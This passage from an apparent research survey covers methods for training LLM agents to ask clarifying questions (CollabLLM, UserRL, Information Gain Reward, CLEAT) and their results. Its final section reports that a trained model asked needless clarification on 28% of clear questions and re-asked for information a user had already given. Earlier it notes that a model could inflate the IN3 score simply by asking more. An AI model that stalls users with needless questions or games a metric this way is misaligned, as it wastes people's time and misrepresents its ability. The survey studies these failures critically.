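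With a complete list of candidates, the trainer can score a question as soon as the agent asks it. In most tasks, the question's benefit appears only later. If the agent asks which client the manager means, opens the shared folder and then sends the right email, it succeeds only when it sends the email. The trainer then has to work out how much of that success to credit to the question.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this by simulating what happens next. After each possible message from the model, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The message earns the average score of these continuations:

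score = task success − penalty for length + rating for engagement

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. Another asks about the user's preferences. A model judging only the immediate response preferred the first. A test of the code gave both zero, because the first response's code was wrong and the second contained no code. When the score included two more turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

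This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5% and the share of its programs that passed their tests from 9.3% to 13.0%. Telling the untrained model to ask questions gave 12.5% and 11.0%. Engagement ratings on document writing doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewarded engagement directly.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compare several ways of sharing out credit within a conversation. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. Suppose an agent asks a useful question, then a pointless one, and then gives the right answer for 1 point. With an illustrative discount of 0.8 per turn, the credit would be:

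| Turn | Credit only where the points arrive | Equal credit | Credit for later points, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Pointless question | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first scheme doesn't reward questions, and training with it collapsed. The other two reward questions regardless of whether they are useful. Discounting even gives the pointless question more reward than the useful one, because it came later.

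Comparing whole conversations helps to correct this. An attempt without the pointless question would reach the answer a turn earlier. If the score discounts points earned later, the shorter attempt gets 0.80 and the longer one 0.64, whereas a simple total gives both 1. When each turn received equal credit, switching from simple totals to discounted ones raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.508 to 0.565 across eight kinds of task. Changing how credit was divided among the turns made less difference.

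### Rewarding movement towards the true goal

Another option is to reward a question as soon as the user replies, according to how much the reply helps the model identify what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, call this the Information Gain Reward. During training, the researchers have a written description of the user's true goal. They measure how probable the model finds this text before and after the exchange:

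reward = [log P(goal after the reply) − log P(goal before the question)] ÷ length of the goal in tokens

Suppose the goal is "send the third draft to Northgate", and the model gives its tokens an average probability of 20%. If the reply to "Which client?" raises this to 30%, the reward is log(0.30 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.41. If a pointless exchange lowers it to 18%, the reward is −0.11. Not asking leaves the probability unchanged, so the reward is zero, which is better than the reward for a distracting question.

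The researchers had the simulated user disclose information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed the goal no matter what the model asked, the model could have earned high rewards without learning to ask anything specific.

One study trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to work alongside an agent on τ-bench tasks in which the customer's opening request was vague. The small model read the results of the agent's tool calls and decided whether to ask the customer a question. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8%, close to the 18.0% the agent reached with full information. Missing information therefore lowered this agent's success rate by only 2.6 points, and most of its failures had other causes.

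In another version, the researchers rewarded a high final probability instead of the change in probability, and success fell to 12.8%. They take this as evidence that measuring the change is essential. By the paper's own formulas, however, this choice should make no difference. Training compares several questions asked at the same point in a conversation. These questions all share the same starting probability, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking or the gaps between them. The drop probably came from something else, such as how each version scored silence, or from chance.

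### Comparing what happens with and without the question

A reply can tell the agent something new about the user without helping it complete the task. If two flights differ only in arrival time, knowing which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose between them. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore reward a question for improving the outcome.

From the same point in a conversation, they let the agent continue several times after asking a particular question and several times without it:

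value of asking = average result after asking − average result without it

Suppose the agent sends the right email in three of four runs after asking "Which client?" and in one of four without asking. The question is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. In the runs without the question, the agent may still ask questions later, so the difference measures only what this question adds. This method handles delayed credit directly because both sets of runs continue to the end of the task.

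A question's value changes as the agent learns. If the agent learns to look for the client in the sent mail and succeeds in three of four runs without asking, the same question has no value. CLEAT therefore repeats the comparisons throughout training and uses the results to train both the agent and a small controller that predicts the value of each question. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent proceed.

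These are some of the results with Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Untrained | Best competing method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel preferences | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Whether to ask (IN3) | 65.7% | 77.5% | 83.95% |
| Customer service, airline | 23.8% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Customer service, retail | 20.9% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Questions with missing information | 38.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |

The gain on travel is large, but in the last three rows CLEAT leads the best competitor by at most 2.5 points, which is about the difference between repeated training runs.

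The IN3 result is weaker than it looks because a program that always asked would score 88% on that test, so a model could improve its score just by asking more often. CLEAT's questions also recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, which is better evidence that it asked about the right things.

On the questions with missing information, CLEAT answered 48.4% correctly but resolved every missing point in only 34.9%. At least some of its correct answers, like the lucky guesses in EgoUseBench, must have come without all the required information.

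Part of the improvement is in the agent itself, since the trained agent still scored 59.5% on travel without the controller. When training used information gain instead of the value of asking to choose which questions to try, scores were lower in all six settings the researchers compared.

### Do the gains carry over?

Training helps on unfamiliar tasks, but usually less than on familiar ones. In *UserRL*, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.14 to 0.51 on travel planning, which it had practised. Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on a guessing game it had not practised, and barely changed on web search (0.856 to 0.864). The model first learned to imitate conversations by GPT-4o, so these gains don't come from reinforcement learning alone. CLEAT gained 37 points on travel and 8.6 on the same unfamiliar guessing game.

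The Information Gain Reward seems to be an exception. Its question-asking model was trained on retail conversations, yet across five agents it raised success by 5.4 points on airline tasks and 1.4 points on retail tasks. However, there are only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained an agent with this reward in their own set-up, it scored 25.0% on airline tasks, compared with 23.8% for the untrained model, but 18.0% on retail tasks, compared with 20.9%.

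The best evidence from real users comes from *CollabLLM*, which had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with help from either the trained model or the original one. They began with only a rough idea of what they wanted, unlike people who play a customer from a script. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Telling the original model to ask questions didn't work as well as training, since people took 15.6% less time with the trained model than with that version.

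Qian and colleagues also tested their trained models on the guessing game with people instead of the simulated user. The smaller model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 and the larger model's from 0.56 to 0.78. People were more helpful than the simulated user, which said only yes, no or maybe. They gave hints, such as that an event happened in the past "but not that far". The researchers didn't report how an untrained model did with the same people, so the test doesn't show whether training helped with people.

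It is less clear whether strong models would benefit from training, because the trained models in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Deng and colleagues paired their small trained question-asker with larger agents, and DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.7%. An untrained Qwen3-8B in the same role raised it to 39.6%, so the gain came from adding a question-asker rather than from training it. The trained model did ask fewer questions, averaging 0.7 per task compared with 2.7 for the untrained one.

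Stronger models may also have less to gain from asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that interaction helped Claude Sonnet 4 less than Sonnet 3.5, and in Battleship, GPT-5 gained little when a program chose its questions. But the newest agents in PersonaCUABench still asked mostly about things the user had already said, a habit that training could change.

### Do trained agents ask needless questions?

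Training an agent to ask clarifying questions can make it ask them when it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues trained their model on programming conversations, then tested it on a mix of ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. The model was supposed to ask for clarification only when a question was ambiguous, and otherwise answer it.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear |
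|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| The same model after training | 52.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |

The trained model caught many more ambiguous questions, but it also asked for needless clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If asking needlessly is as bad as missing an ambiguity, the trained model does better only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. In the study with real users, one participant complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

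The length penalty in *CollabLLM* was evidently not enough to prevent this. The later methods give the model a clearer reason not to ask, because a question has to earn more than the zero reward for not asking. With the Information Gain Reward, the small model went from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3, while the agent's success rate rose. But that reward doesn't penalize taking up the user's time, so a question that reveals even a little still earns more than not asking. CLEAT can include such a penalty in the result it measures, provided the designer decides how much to penalize an interruption.
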